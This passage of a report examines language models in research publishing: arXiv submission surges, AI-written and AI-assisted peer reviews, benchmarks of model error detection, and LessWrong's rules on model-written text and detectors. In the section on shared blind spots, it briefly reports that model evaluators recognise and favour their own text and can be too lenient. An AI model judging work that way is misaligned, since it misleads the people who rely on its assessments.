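arXiv's figures are much larger and more systematic. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, gives 9,869 submissions for September 2016, 20,569 for September 2024 and 40,363 for September 2026. The last of these months also generated almost 9,000 support tickets, about 22 for every 100 submissions. For September 2025, a Polish news report, RMF24's *Upadek cennego archiwum. Naukowcy tracą kontrolę na rzecz AI?* (2026), gives 26,646. October 2026 set another record of 42,152, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026), although arXiv had limited each author's submissions from the first of that month.

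From 2016 to 2024, September submissions grew by just under 10% a year. They then grew by 30% in 2025 and 51% in 2026. If the earlier rate had continued, there would have been about 24,700 submissions in September 2026. The actual number was about 15,700 higher, so 39% of that month's submissions were above the trend.

This excess doesn't measure how many papers models wrote, because some of it must come from the boom in AI research, which would have produced more papers even without language models, and some papers below the trend line also had a model's help. Growth has also been very uneven. The Insider (2026) reports that submissions to cs.AI, arXiv's category for artificial intelligence, rose more than sixfold in two years. (Gault (2026), a reporter at the news site 404 Media, gives this figure for all of computer science, but Avasthi also gives it for cs.AI alone.) Both the research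 boom and model use could explain this rise, since AI has attracted the most new people and its researchers probably use models most.

Theoretical physicists have access to the same models, but the number of papers they post had risen much less by early 2026. In *Looks Like it is Happening…* (2026), the blogger Peter Woit first counted 581 papers on high-energy theory for the first half of February 2026, compared with 333 a year earlier, and thought a surge had begun. A commenter pointed out that his search used the date of each paper's latest version, which always inflates the count for recent weeks because it includes revised older papers. By original date, the count rose from 276 to 311, or 13%. The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder commented that even correct counts are hard to interpret, because the number of scientists keeps growing, arXiv has changed its rules several times, and papers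 that moderators reject quickly don't appear in searches.

The best sign that models are driving part of the growth is the rise in submissions per author. A growing field has more authors, but that doesn't obviously explain why each of them would write more. Boboris reports a sharp increase in submissions per author across open repositories but gives no figure. This is consistent with Kusumegi and colleagues' finding that output rose among authors who began using models.

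arXiv's own people have described the source of the problem differently at different times. In October 2025 Ginsparg told Singh that the surge came mainly from new submitters, not from long-time contributors. A year later Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, blamed a relatively small proportion of authors who submit many low-quality papers. Both could be right, because in January 2026 arXiv began requiring new authors to get an endorsement from an established one, which would have kept some newcomers out. Neither man gave a breakdown that would settle it.

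### Strain on the people who check

More submissions can lead to worse checking when the number of checkers doesn't grow as fast, and on preprint servers it apparently hasn't. Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, told CERN Courier (2026) that the rising number of papers held back for a closer look puts "a major strain" on staff and volunteers. Rejection rates have also risen, but more slowly than the number held back. The moderators of engrXiv, a small engineering server, describe in their *wrap of 2025* (2025) papers that were coherent enough to pass a casual glance but full of nonsense. They moderated more aggressively and declined about half of what they received.

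SocArXiv also rejects a larger share of submissions than it used to, but it accepted 3,162 new papers in 2025, 20% more than in 2024. Its moderators hope the increase reflects growth in human research, but it could also mean that more flawed papers got through, as in the third row of the table. The number of acceptances alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

Dietterich says that good papers can wait days or weeks while moderators deal with bad ones. But in July 2026 an author whose own submission had got stuck collected the dates of 63,847 arXiv papers, going back to January 2015, and found no sustained increase in the time between submission and appearance. For cs.AI, the median was one working day and the average about two. Waits were much longer in Computers and Society, a category that includes a lot of writing on AI policy, where one paper in ten took at least 21 working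 days. This is possibly because many authors file papers under the wrong subject and moderators have to move them.

This analysis doesn't refute Dietterich, because it covers only papers that eventually appeared, omitting any still on hold, and ends before the record months of September and October. It does suggest that until mid-2026 most authors hardly noticed the strain and a minority experienced most of the delay.

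At conferences, the number of papers per reviewer matters more than the total. According to its programme chairs, NeurIPS 2025 had 21,575 main-track submissions and 20,518 reviewers, or about 1.05 papers per reviewer. If every paper gets four reviews, each reviewer has to write about 4.2 on average. Submissions rose from 3,240 in 2017 to 9,467 in 2020, well before ChatGPT, so language models are not the main reason for the conference's size.

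The effect on reviewers depends on why submissions grow. The main machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, recruit many of their reviewers from the people who submit papers. When new people enter the field, some of them can review, so the load on each person need not rise, although the average reviewer will have less experience. When the same people write more papers with a model's help, the number of available reviewers does not grow. If everyone's output rose by 36%, as it did among the arXiv authors in Kusumegi and colleagues' study, the 4.2 reviews would become 5.7.

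### Good work from unknown authors

Moderators are the first to see a large volume of posts, but some of those posts also reach readers. *Wholly AI-generated posts should not be allowed on the EA Forum* is a complaint by a daily reader of the forum who wants to give new users a chance. The reader describes 15 to 20 posts a day, mostly by newcomers and with long, vague titles, and finds even going through the titles tiring. In this reader's experience, a new user's post that is long, complicated and has no votes usually turns out to be entirely model-written.

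Each reader has good reason to skip such posts, but this hurts the careful newcomer. In the example's unfiltered queue, sound work falls from one piece in two to one in six, so someone opening posts at random must open an average of six, rather than two, to find a good one. Many people will stop trying, and the newcomer's post will then get no votes, which makes it look like the rest.

Low-quality LLM-written posts on LessWrong could affect the supply of future researchers. A commenter responding to Raemon in early 2026 described the site as partly a training ground for alignment research, where moderators had accepted weaker posts from students because feedback helps students improve. Once LLM-written posts are as good as students' early work, moderators can't use a minimum quality standard to separate them. Keeping the standard low lets in so many LLM-written posts that they drown out the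 students, but raising it shuts the students out too. The commenter proposed a separate channel for student work. All of this is argument, and no one seems to have counted how many promising newcomers have given up.

LessWrong's public list of rejected posts could supply part of the answer, and *[New] Rejected Content Section* invites readers to look for good posts that moderators wrongly rejected. Experts could grade a random sample of posts without knowing which had been accepted. This would show the share of sound work that moderators reject, which in the example rises from 20% to 30% when reviewers hurry. It would miss newcomers whose posts were accepted and then ignored.

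When prose no longer helps readers judge a paper, a known name becomes more useful. Ginsparg told Singh that arXiv's filter had always been closer to "career review" than to peer review. Experienced moderators could often decide at a glance because they knew the authors, the subfield and its recurring arguments. Ginsparg says models have broken this method for papers from strangers. It still works for papers from people the moderator knows, so moderators and readers have a reason to rely on names even more. That would favour established researchers whether or not their latest paper is good, and hurt outsiders with unusual ideas. Ginsparg describes how moderators work but gives no acceptance rates by author, so his account doesn't show how far this has gone.

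Defences against slop delay some careful work. Since late 2025, arXiv has asked for proof of peer review before it posts position papers and literature reviews in computer science. 404 Media quotes arXiv's explanation that language models make papers "fast and easy to write", especially those without new research results. Much conceptual alignment work is written as position papers, so a careful author may now wait months for a conference's decision or settle for a forum post.

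### Experts who stop reading

Open criticism depends on the right expert seeing a piece of work, and there are scattered reports that experts are reading less. The particle physicist Kevin Zhou wrote in the comments on Woit's post that senior colleagues urged him to check arXiv every day when he was a student, but that he now meets senior people who say they no longer read it at all. He noticed fewer interesting papers before he noticed more papers overall, and his local journal club was struggling to find new ones worth discussing. He also kept a folder of obviously model-written papers in his narrow area. These went from one a month to one a week during 2025, and he stopped keeping track in 2026.

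Zhou expects people to retreat to private channels such as Slack, or to talk at the coffee machine. He is one commenter, and physicists may have had other reasons to read less. But if alignment researchers did the same, someone who could refute a flawed public post would be less likely to read it, and newcomers without contacts wouldn't hear the criticism experts exchanged in private.

Others keep reading with a model's help. According to RMF24, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard says it has become impossible to go through all the new papers each day without AI tools to pick out the most valuable. Such tools could find a good paper by an unknown author that busy people would have skipped. But if experts all use one model to choose, they will tend to miss the same papers, whereas experts skimming the list themselves would miss different ones.

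### A narrower choice of topics

Making papers easier to write may also change which subjects people work on, however reviewers respond. The largest relevant study, by Hao, Xu, Li and Evans, appeared in *Nature* in 2026 and covers 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI in their research published about three times as many papers as those who didn't and received almost five times as many citations. Yet the range of topics studied was 4.63% smaller with AI, and scientists engaged with each other's work 22% less. Hao et al. attribute the narrowing to a shift towards areas with plenty of data.

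The study measured these effects, unlike most reports from forums and preprint servers, but it covered AI tools in general. Its papers go back to 1980, so most were written before ChatGPT, and much of the AI in them analysed data instead of drafting text. Scientists also chose whether to use AI, and those who did may have been more productive to begin with. The study therefore doesn't show that language models narrow research, let alone alignment research.

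A similar shift could happen in alignment, with work concentrating on problems that have benchmarks as it does elsewhere on problems with plentiful data. Chen and colleagues' agents, for instance, worked only on faults that already had benchmarks. If agents multiply the papers on such faults while people keep studying the unmeasured ones at the same pace, work on unmeasured faults will become a smaller share of the literature, and readers or funders who judge by volume could easily conclude that those faults matter less.

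## What model reviewers catch and miss

Language models can read papers as quickly as they write them, so overloaded reviewers and conferences have begun to use them for peer review. Some reviewers have a model write their reviews, and some conferences have a model advise reviewers on the paper or on the wording of their reviews. Authors, reviewers and editors can also have a model search a paper for errors without asking it whether the paper deserves publication.

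### Reviews written in a person's place

In 2025 Graham Neubig of Carnegie Mellon University and other researchers grew suspicious of the reviews their papers had received from the ICLR 2026 conference, because the reviews were unusually verbose and asked for odd statistical analyses. According to Slashdot's *Major AI Conference Flooded With Peer Reviews Written Fully By AI*, Neubig offered a reward to anyone who could scan the submissions for AI-generated text, and the head of the detector company Pangram responded. Pangram classified 15,899 of the 75,800 reviews (21%) as fully AI-generated and found some AI involvement in more than half.

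Pangram sells detection software, so it benefits from reporting a high number. But when it ran a newer version of its detector on reviews from 2022, it flagged none as fully AI-generated, so false positives probably don't explain the 21%. The larger figure is less worrying because it includes reviewers who only used a model to polish their English. Even a fully AI-generated review could come from someone who read the paper and gave the model notes.

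ICLR allowed reviewers to use models if they disclosed it and took responsibility for the result, so the 21% doesn't count rule violations. ICML 2026 had stricter rules. ICML's *Intro LLM Policy* explains that reviewers said whether they wanted to work with or without models, authors could insist on reviewers who didn't use them, and the conference matched the two. ICML's *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (2026) reports that the conference rejected 497 papers, about 2% of submissions, because 398 reviewers who had also submitted papers used a model after agreeing not to. Intelligibberish's *ICML Rejects 497 Papers After Catching Reviewers Using AI Through Hidden Watermarks* puts the total caught at 506 reviewers, apparently because some had no paper to reject. Those 506 reviewers wrote 795 reviews with a model, about 1% of all reviews.

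ICML's 1% covers only reviewers who had promised not to use a model and were caught using one, while Pangram looked for model use of any kind, so the figure doesn't show that model use was rarer at ICML than at ICLR. ICML also assigned some reviewers to one policy or the other at random, which could show whether model use changes the outcome of reviewing. ICML's *LLM Policy* says the organisers might publish the results.

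A model-written review can mislead the people who decide on a paper, because they may count it as a separate expert opinion. ICLR 2026 had about four reviews per paper. If the fully AI-generated reviews were spread at random, about 61% of papers had at least one and 20% had two or more. If two reviewers pasted the same paper into the same chatbot and it found no problems, they would appear to have reached that conclusion independently.

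The value of such a review depends heavily on the model. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 180 errors in 15 recent machine-learning preprints and gave three models a one-sentence request for a referee report, as a hurried reviewer might. GPT-5.5 caught 63.9% of the errors, Claude Opus 4.7 caught 43.9% and Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 11.1%. With a prompt of almost a thousand lines on what to check, the figures rose to 81.1%, 72.2% and 51.1%, respectively. An editor who isn't told that a model wrote a review doesn't know which model or prompt the reviewer used.

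### Advice to human reviewers

ICLR tested a more limited use in late 2024, during reviewing for its 2025 conference. Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues built a system that used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to check reviews for vague criticism, questions the submission already answered, and unprofessional remarks (*Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, 2025). About an hour after a reviewer posted a review, the system could send them private suggestions, which they were free to ignore.

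The team randomly divided papers into three groups, in which none, half or all of the reviews were eligible for feedback. This put 22,467 reviews in the feedback group and 22,364 in the control group. In the feedback group, 18,946 reviews received it, and most of the others didn't seem to need it. Reviewers revised 26.6% of the reviews that received feedback, compared with 9.4% in the control group. On average, reviews in the feedback group grew by 21 words and those in the control group by 7.

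Two AI researchers compared 100 revised reviews with the originals without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised version 89% of the time. But the team had chosen only reviews whose writers had adopted more than 60% of the suggestions, so the result doesn't describe a typical review. Authors wrote slightly longer replies to reviewers in the feedback group. Acceptance rates were 32.3% for papers with at least one review in that group and 30.8% for the rest, a difference that could be due to chance.

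None of these measures shows whether the reviews became more correct. Thakkar and colleagues designed the system to improve reviewers' existing comments rather than suggest new ones, so it wasn't meant to find errors that reviewers had missed. It could correct a misreading, but this was rare because it had to quote a passage that contradicted the reviewer. In one case, a reviewer asked how a method performed on Llama, and the system pointed to a table of results for Llama 2. The reviewer then asked about Llama 3 instead.

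The AAAI-26 conference went further and gave each of the 22,977 papers that reached full review in the main track a complete, clearly labelled AI review alongside at least two human ones (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026, *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*). The system used GPT-5 to examine a paper's story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance in separate stages, with tools for running code and searching the web. It then criticised and revised its own draft. It gave no scores and replaced no human reviewer. Generating all the reviews took less than a day in total, and each cost less than a dollar.

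The organisers received 5,834 survey responses, of which 2,009 concerned AI reviews and the rest human ones. On a scale from −2 to 2, respondents rated the AI reviews 0.67 higher than the human ones for identifying technical errors and 0.61 higher for raising points they hadn't considered. They also thought the AI reviews put more emphasis on minor issues and contained more technical errors. Overall, 53.9% found the AI reviews useful and 20.2% didn't.

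People chose whether to respond, and authors were more favourable than reviewers. Their answers are also weak evidence of correctness, because an author can often tell whether an error that a review points out is real but cannot know how many errors the review missed. Among the reviewers and the senior members who oversaw them, 46.6% agreed that the AI review had found something a person would have struggled to catch, and 49.4% that it had missed something a person would probably have caught. Only 13.8% said that it had changed their view of the paper.

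In a separate test of correctness, Biswas and colleagues planted 783 errors in papers from the previous year's conference. The full system caught 64% of them, and a single prompt to a model caught 43%. The system did best on errors of correctness (76%) and worst on errors about a paper's significance (45%). The stage that checks significance caught 53% of those, but the final review left some of them out. The team didn't measure how many of the system's other objections were wrong. They checked 1,356 references in 100 sampled reviews and found one mistake, a real paper listed with the wrong venue.

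### Searching a paper for errors

A model that searches for errors can miss real ones or report false ones. Suppose a paper contains five errors, and a model raises ten objections, four of which each point to a different real error. Its recall, the share of errors it found, is 4/5, or 80%. Its precision, the share of its objections that were right, is 4/10, or 40%. Recall matters most to someone who relies on the model's report that a paper has no errors, while precision matters most to whoever has to check the objections. A model could reach perfect recall by objecting to every sentence, but that wouldn't save reviewers any time.

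In an early test described in *Large language models for automated scholarly paper review* (2025), models reviewed 13 computer-science papers, each with one planted error, and found the error in 7 of them. Models did much worse at finding errors that authors had made themselves. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) introduced SPOT, a benchmark of 83 papers from ten fields with 91 errors serious enough for a correction or retraction, all acknowledged by the papers' own authors. The best model, OpenAI's o3, had a recall of 21.1% and a precision of 6.1%, so about 15 of every 16 objections matched none of the acknowledged errors. Over eight runs, the models seldom found the same errors again.

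A year later, Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues at Google reported far better results on part of the same benchmark, 29 errors in equations and proofs from mathematics and computer-science papers (*Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool*, 2026). A single call to Gemini 3.1 Pro found 16 of the errors, and their tool, built on the same model, found 26. The tool divides a paper into sections, spends more computing time on the difficult ones, and merges the reports. Calling a model many times also raises recall, but someone has to read all the output. If each call produces ten objections and has a 10% chance of finding the one critical error, ten calls produce about 100 objections to check.

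The Google team's 26 out of 29 can't be compared directly with o3's 21.1%, because the team chose one type of error and graded answers less strictly. It also didn't report precision. The retractions were public, so a 2026 model's training data might have included some of them.

Google also offered an earlier version of the tool to authors before they submitted to ICML and STOC, a conference on theoretical computer science. The tool reviewed more than 4,700 submissions. In a survey, 35.4% of 733 ICML authors and 11.6% of 124 STOC authors said it had found a significant error in their theory, meaning one that took more than an hour to fix. Yet only 64.8% of the ICML group and 55.8% of the STOC group found the feedback mostly or entirely factual. Authors know their own papers well enough to dismiss a false objection, but a hurried reviewer might copy it into a review.

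Zubeldia and colleagues measured false alarms as well as recall. They planted a total of 357 errors in the machine-learning preprints and 15 astrophysics preprints, and had each system review the untouched originals too. The table compares GPT-5.5, given the long prompt, with the team's own system, Skepthical, which uses models from three companies, checks equations with computer algebra and numbers with code, and reads the works a paper cites.

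| Share of planted errors found | GPT-5.5, machine learning | Skepthical, machine learning | GPT-5.5, astrophysics | Skepthical, astrophysics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misused citations | 57.8% | 53.3% | 18.2% | 46.7% |
| Numbers | 91.1% | 91.1% | 79.5% | 80.0% |
| Mathematics | 91.1% | 77.8% | 75.6% | 73.8% |
| General problems | 84.4% | 84.4% | 72.7% | 82.2% |
| All | 81.1% | 76.7% | 61.3% | 70.6% |

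Most of the planted citation errors attributed a claim to a real work that doesn't support it, which reference checkers can't detect. On astrophysics papers, no system except Skepthical found more than 26.7% of the planted citation errors. Skepthical had to download the cited papers, while the coding agent Claude Code could have but never did. On machine-learning papers, reading the sources made little difference, perhaps because the models' training data already covered that literature well. Alignment papers often cite recent forum posts, which are less likely to be in a model's training data, so the astrophysics result may apply better to them.

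On the untouched papers, fewer than 10% of most systems' objections were clearly false. GPT-5.5 with the long prompt did slightly worse on machine learning, where 9 of its 69 objections were false. Across the stronger systems, mathematical objections were false much more often than general ones, at 30% in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning, compared with 3% for general objections. A reader who can't follow the mathematics therefore can't safely rely on a model's claim that a proof is wrong.

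The samples are small, the papers are short, and other models did most of the grading. The test covers only errors that someone can point to in the text. Zubeldia and colleagues excluded missing controls, poorly designed experiments and doubtful interpretations, the main faults human experts found in the agents' papers on personality traits and TabPFN.

*Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (Nguyen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested for faults closer to these by planting false claims, faulty reasoning and experimental design errors, as well as mathematical mistakes, in papers from eight fields. The best system, OpenAIReview running on GPT-5.5, found 71.6% of the planted errors. It reads a paper passage by passage and keeps a running summary of definitions and claims, so it can compare statements that are far apart. This raised detection of faulty reasoning from 36.8% with a simple prompt to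 68.4%. When the team put the system online, users liked 1.44 of its comments for every one they disliked. Their complaints were mostly about false alarms and trivial points.

Unsound papers can still get past model reviewers. Dycke and Gurevych (2025), cited by Zubeldia and colleagues, found that automatic reviewers failed to detect faulty reasoning in research papers.

### Errors in published AI papers

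The same kind of tool can measure how many errors human reviewers let through. *To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon et al., 2025) used GPT-5 to check 2,500 papers published at ICLR, at NeurIPS and in the journal TMLR. One call to the model looked for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas, miscalculations and tables that contradict the text, and a second tried to remove false alarms. The checker reported an average of 4.66 mistakes per paper and at least one in 99.2% of papers. Most were minor, but it flagged at least one potentially serious mistake in 23.8% of the ICLR papers, 30.8% of the NeurIPS papers and 36.0% of the TMLR papers. One paper overstated the size of a dataset by a factor of 100.

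Bianchi and colleagues validated their checker by reviewing all 316 of its objections to 60 papers, and confirmed 263, a precision of 83.2%. They also planted 90 errors in their own papers, and the checker found 60%. If both rates held for the whole collection, the true average would be about 4.66 × 0.832/0.6, or 6.5 mistakes per paper. This is only a rough estimate, because the team was judging a checker it had built and had chosen the 60 papers from those with at least one potentially serious objection. Real errors may also be easier or harder to find than planted ones.

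Reported mistakes in NeurIPS papers rose from an average of 3.8 per paper in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025. The average also rose when the checker read only the first ten pages, so longer appendices don't fully explain the increase. The study doesn't establish whether language models contributed to the increase.

These results cast some doubt on the very low precision reported for SPOT. Son and colleagues counted every objection that wasn't on their list as false, because they thought the papers were unlikely to contain other real errors. If their papers resemble those in the later study, some of o3's objections that were counted as false were probably correct.

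### Shared blind spots

A model reviewing research may miss the same errors that models make when writing it. If similar training leaves the author's model and the reviewer's model with the same weakness, the reviewer's model will tend to approve the resulting errors.

Checking a paper with a model can also add almost nothing if the author has already used the same model. Suppose a draft contains ten errors, and a model finds seven, which the author fixes. If the conference then uses the same model, and it flags the same errors each time, it will find none of the remaining three. A model with the same recall but independent blind spots would find about two. Jayaram and colleagues add that giving such tools to authors can make a weak paper look stronger by removing its obvious flaws, so human reviewers have to work harder to recognise it as weak.

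Testing several models on the same errors can show how much their misses overlap. Nguyen and colleagues ran OpenAIReview on six models. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and tested 11 systems, some of which were the same model with different settings. If the systems missed errors independently, the share missed by all of them would be the product of their individual miss rates. The last column of the table shows how many of the best system's misses the others would have found in that case.

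| Test | Best system alone | All systems together | Best system's misses that others found | Expected if misses were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and colleagues | 71.6% | 83.3% | 41% | 98% |
| Litvak | 71% | 93% | 76% | over 99% |

The errors that different models miss overlap a good deal, though far from completely. Some of the overlap must come from errors that are hard for any reader, including people, rather than from similar training. Using a different model for the second check helps. In Litvak's test, running the same model three times found no additional errors. But combining systems also combines their false alarms. Litvak's 11 systems made 3,641 comments on ten papers, and nobody checked how many of the comments that didn't match a planted error were right.

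All seven errors that every system missed were omissions. In one paper, Litvak had deleted the statement that the authors had reported all their measures and exclusions, along with the details of preregistration (a public record of the plan, made before the study). A careful reviewer would then ask whether the authors had tried several analyses and reported the best, but none of the systems' reviews included this question. Models may therefore also be weak at noticing unstated assumptions, such as the assumption in the off-switch example that the human never errs. Seven cases in one field are too few to settle this, and Litvak checked only some of the planted errors by hand.

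Tests with planted errors also leave out the most worrying kind, those that a model makes because it can't recognise them as errors. A better test would collect mistakes that models made in their own research and experts later found, then check which models catch them. Kirgis and colleagues' study offers a little evidence of this sort. Its automated reviewers raised many of the experts' objections, so models could detect those faults.

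Language models used as evaluators can also recognise and favour text they have generated, as Panickssery, Bowman and Feng reported in 2024. That result predates today's models, but it is one reason Zubeldia and colleagues used judges from three companies. Model reviewers may also be too kind. Nguyen and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Li and others in which model-written reviews emphasised strengths over weaknesses and were hardly more critical of worse papers. Nguyen and colleagues' own results are more encouraging. Given one highly regarded and one poorly regarded paper, OpenAIReview with GPT-5.5 made more comments on the poorly regarded one 83% of the time. However, the papers dated from 2021 and 2022, so the model may have learnt which ones had become well known.

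### Human reviewers as a comparison

Human review is not a high standard to beat. Every paper Bianchi and colleagues examined had passed human review. Jayaram and colleagues note that reviewers rarely check the proofs in STOC submissions in full, so many of the errors their tool found would probably have gone unnoticed.

Reviewers also disagree about which papers to accept. In 2021 NeurIPS sent 10% of its submissions to two separate committees, which reached different decisions on 23% of them. The conference accepted 22.7% of papers overall, and two committees accepting that share at random would have disagreed on 35% of papers (2 × 0.227 × 0.773). The actual rate is closer to chance than to full agreement, although it fell to 16% without borderline cases. Some of this disagreement is about taste, so it doesn't show how often reviewers miss errors.

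Zubeldia and colleagues, Biswas and colleagues, and Litvak ran their planted-error tests only on software, so the results don't show whether models or people find more errors. A current model is very likely better than a reviewer with four other papers to read at checking sums, formulas and consistency across a long paper. Judging what matters is a different skill, and the most common complaint in written comments on the AAAI pilot was that the AI reviews judged novelty, significance and impact poorly.

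Disagreement among human reviewers can help find errors. Suppose each of four people catches only 30% of the errors in a paper, and they miss errors independently. Together they catch 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%. A model that catches the same 70% every time still catches only 70% after four reviews. Human misses aren't fully independent either, but a conference that replaced all four people with the same model would get more consistent reviews and might find fewer errors. Adding the model's report to the four human reviews could raise the total to about 93% if its misses were independent of theirs and the people still read the paper themselves.

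## Rules, disclosure and detection on forums and preprint servers

Properly reviewing a paper takes more time than a moderator has, whether a person or a model does the review, so forums and preprint servers have adopted rules that moderators can apply without judging the research. LessWrong's rules depend on whether a person or a model chose the words. arXiv punishes authors who submit a model's output unread, and limits how many papers anyone can submit. None of these rules tests whether a claim is true, so an author can write up a false theorem in their own words, with genuine references, without breaking them.

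### What LessWrong counts as model output

In March 2025 LessWrong banned model-written text from first-time writers' submissions. Its *Policy for LLM Writing on LessWrong* let established users post such text if they spent at least one minute on every 50 words, which is enough to read the text several times and edit it heavily. They also had to add significant value, leave out anything they hadn't verified or didn't understand, and avoid the typical style of an AI assistant. Unedited output could go in a labelled section that readers had to click to open.

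A moderator can see a post's style, but not how long the author spent on it or what the author verified. *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)* replaced these rules in March 2026. In it, the moderators admitted that the style condition had amounted to a ban on model use. They had enforced it fairly consistently on new users and very inconsistently on others.

The new policy depends on where the wording came from. Authors must put model output in a block that names the model.

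| Model output | Exempt |
|---|---|
| Text by a model, even if a person then edited it | Text by a person, with light edits by a model |
| Text by a person, with substantial edits by a model | Text by a person that uses facts, arguments or examples found with a model's help |
| Whole phrases borrowed from a model | Code |

In the discussion below the announcement, the moderators said that a single term or a useful concept picked up from a chat doesn't count as borrowed wording. Authors can also ask a model for criticism and make the changes themselves.

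Avasthi discloses at the top of her complaint about arXiv that she ranted to Claude, had it organise her grievances into a draft, argued with it, and revised whatever she disagreed with. The ideas are hers, but the post would probably count as model output under LessWrong's definition, because Claude wrote the draft.

LessWrong's software now rejects any post that scores above a set threshold on a detector of model-written text. In March 2026 the moderators extended this rule from new users to established ones and said they would also lower the threshold. The software ignores text inside blocks labelled as model-written, but a new user's post is still unlikely to be approved if it consists mostly of such blocks.

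The page with the 2025 policy now directs readers to a newer policy, but keeps its rules for AI agents. An agent may co-author a text if a person with an existing account is the main author, puts substantial effort into the text and vouches for it. An agent may post without a human collaborator only if it has information few people know and has good reason to believe that publishing it would substantially improve humanity's prospects.

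These rules can reduce the harm that TsviBT described, in which readers think a statement is the author's own belief when nobody holds it. They do much less to prevent errors in the research behind a post. One commenter cared more about whether a post's facts came from a model than whether its words did, and mentioned a post on solar storms that the moderators had featured. Its author had used a model for research, which the policy allows. Another user showed the post to an expert and reported that the plasma physics was "mostly wrong". The moderator who had defended featuring the post then tentatively accepted that it had more errors than he would have wanted, but he still thought that its main thesis was fine and that most objections to the use of a model missed the point.

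### What a detector's flag means

To test a detector, researchers collect texts they know people wrote, often from before ChatGPT's release, and have models write others of the same kind. The false-positive rate is the share of human texts that the detector flags, and the false-negative rate is the share of model-written texts that it misses. Both rates depend on the score at which the detector flags a text. If LessWrong lowers that score, it will catch more model-written posts but also reject more human ones.

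People sometimes mistake other figures for a detector's false positive rate, which is the share of human-written texts it flags. One critic of LessWrong's policy cited a study in which GPTZero gave human essays of 350 to 800 words an average 14.75% chance of being model-written. That average doesn't show what share of the essays it flagged. If every essay had scored 14.75% and the detector flagged only scores above 50%, it would have flagged none.

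Early detectors often mistook text by people writing in a second language for AI output. In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023) ran seven detectors on 91 human essays from the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. On average, the detectors flagged 61.3% of the essays as AI-generated, although they made few mistakes on essays by American schoolchildren. Most of the detectors looked for predictable wording, which tends to be more common in writing by people with a smaller vocabulary. When the team had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays, the detectors flagged only 11.6%.

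Newer detectors do much better. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) compared three commercial detectors and an open-source one on texts of many lengths and types. Pangram, which LessWrong apparently uses, had false-positive and false-negative rates close to zero. It was the only detector that could keep false positives to 0.5% or less without losing accuracy. This agrees with Elazar and Antoniak's test of Pangram on older papers.

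Model-edited text is harder to classify. *Almost AI, Almost Human* (Saha and Feizi, 2025) tested detectors on human texts that models had polished to different degrees. The detectors often flagged even minimally polished text and had trouble telling light polishing from heavy. LessWrong's policy depends on this distinction, so a detector that reliably separates purely human text from purely model-written text could still work badly for enforcing the policy. Detectors can also err in the author's favour, as LessWrong's did with Neel Nanda's four model-assisted posts.

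Experienced readers can provide a second check. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust detectors of AI-generated text* (Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, 2025), five such people read 300 articles, and their majority vote misclassified only one. However, posts in a forum's queue rarely get five readers each.

These tests used older models, and their results may not hold for newer ones. In the discussion of LessWrong's 2025 policy, a moderator wrote that new LLM-written submissions had become much harder to identify in the last month or two, and expected the team to lose the ability to identify them within months. A year later the team was relying on its detector more than before, so the prediction seems to have been too pessimistic, at least about detection software. There seems to be no independent test of detectors on alignment writing by non-native speakers,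 and the announcement of the 2026 policy includes no error rates for LessWrong's own posts.

The chance that a flag is correct also depends on how common model-written posts are. Suppose a detector catches 90% of them. The table shows the share of its flags that are correct if it wrongly flags 0.5% of human posts, and if it wrongly flags 5%, as might happen with lightly polished text or posts by second-language writers.

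| Share of posts that are model-written | Correct flags, 0.5% false-positive rate | Correct flags, 5% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 65% | 15% |
| 10% | 95% | 67% |
| 50% | 99% | 95% |

In the first row, models wrote 10 of 1,000 posts. The detector catches 9 of them and, at the lower false-positive rate, also flags about 5 of the 990 posts by people. Among LessWrong's newcomers, many of whom submit model-written text, almost every flag is probably right. LessWrong has also extended automatic rejection to established users, who may submit much less model-written text, so a larger share of the flags on their posts will be wrong.

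A detector's flag is a good reason for a person to review an established user's post, but not to reject it unread. Even if a model did write the text, the author may have checked every sentence.

### The dispute over labels

Nanda objected that a single label lumps careful use of models together with careless use. Read literally, the policy would have required him to label several of his most popular posts as model output. He said he would have broken the rule or moved the posts to a personal blog, because he expected readers to assume a labelled block was probably slop and skip it. He proposed a tag with several levels, so authors could state how much a model had contributed.

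A moderator replied that marking a post as half model-written wouldn't solve the problem, because LessWrong authors often write things like "I was surprised by X" and readers couldn't tell from the tag which surprises were real. But the moderators decided that Nanda's posts were fine without labels. They considered dictation a different use of a model, and judged the editing light overall because Nanda edits the result himself. Other authors who have used a model heavily but stand behind every statement can message the team before publishing and ask to skip the blocks.

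This answers the objection for Nanda, but less well for authors the moderators don't know. Nanda said that the written policy hadn't led him to expect the exemption, and it should have. Another user complained that the real rule seemed to be whether a text set off a detector or made a moderator suspicious. Newcomers can't predict that, and the team openly distrusts their assurances that they stand behind their posts.

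The labels are also difficult to design. LessWrong marked the blocks with a different font and a small heading so that readers could find out where text came from without constant reminders. Several readers missed the block in the announcement, and one nearly complained that the post broke its own policy. A more obvious block would inform more people, but it would also make it easier to skip good work, which was Nanda's worry.

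Readers disagreed about how much good work they would miss by skipping posts written with a model. One had never found a post with moderate model involvement worth the time. Another said Jan Kulveit's posts had stayed just as valuable after he began writing with a model. Ratings of labelled posts with the labels removed would give better evidence than either impression.

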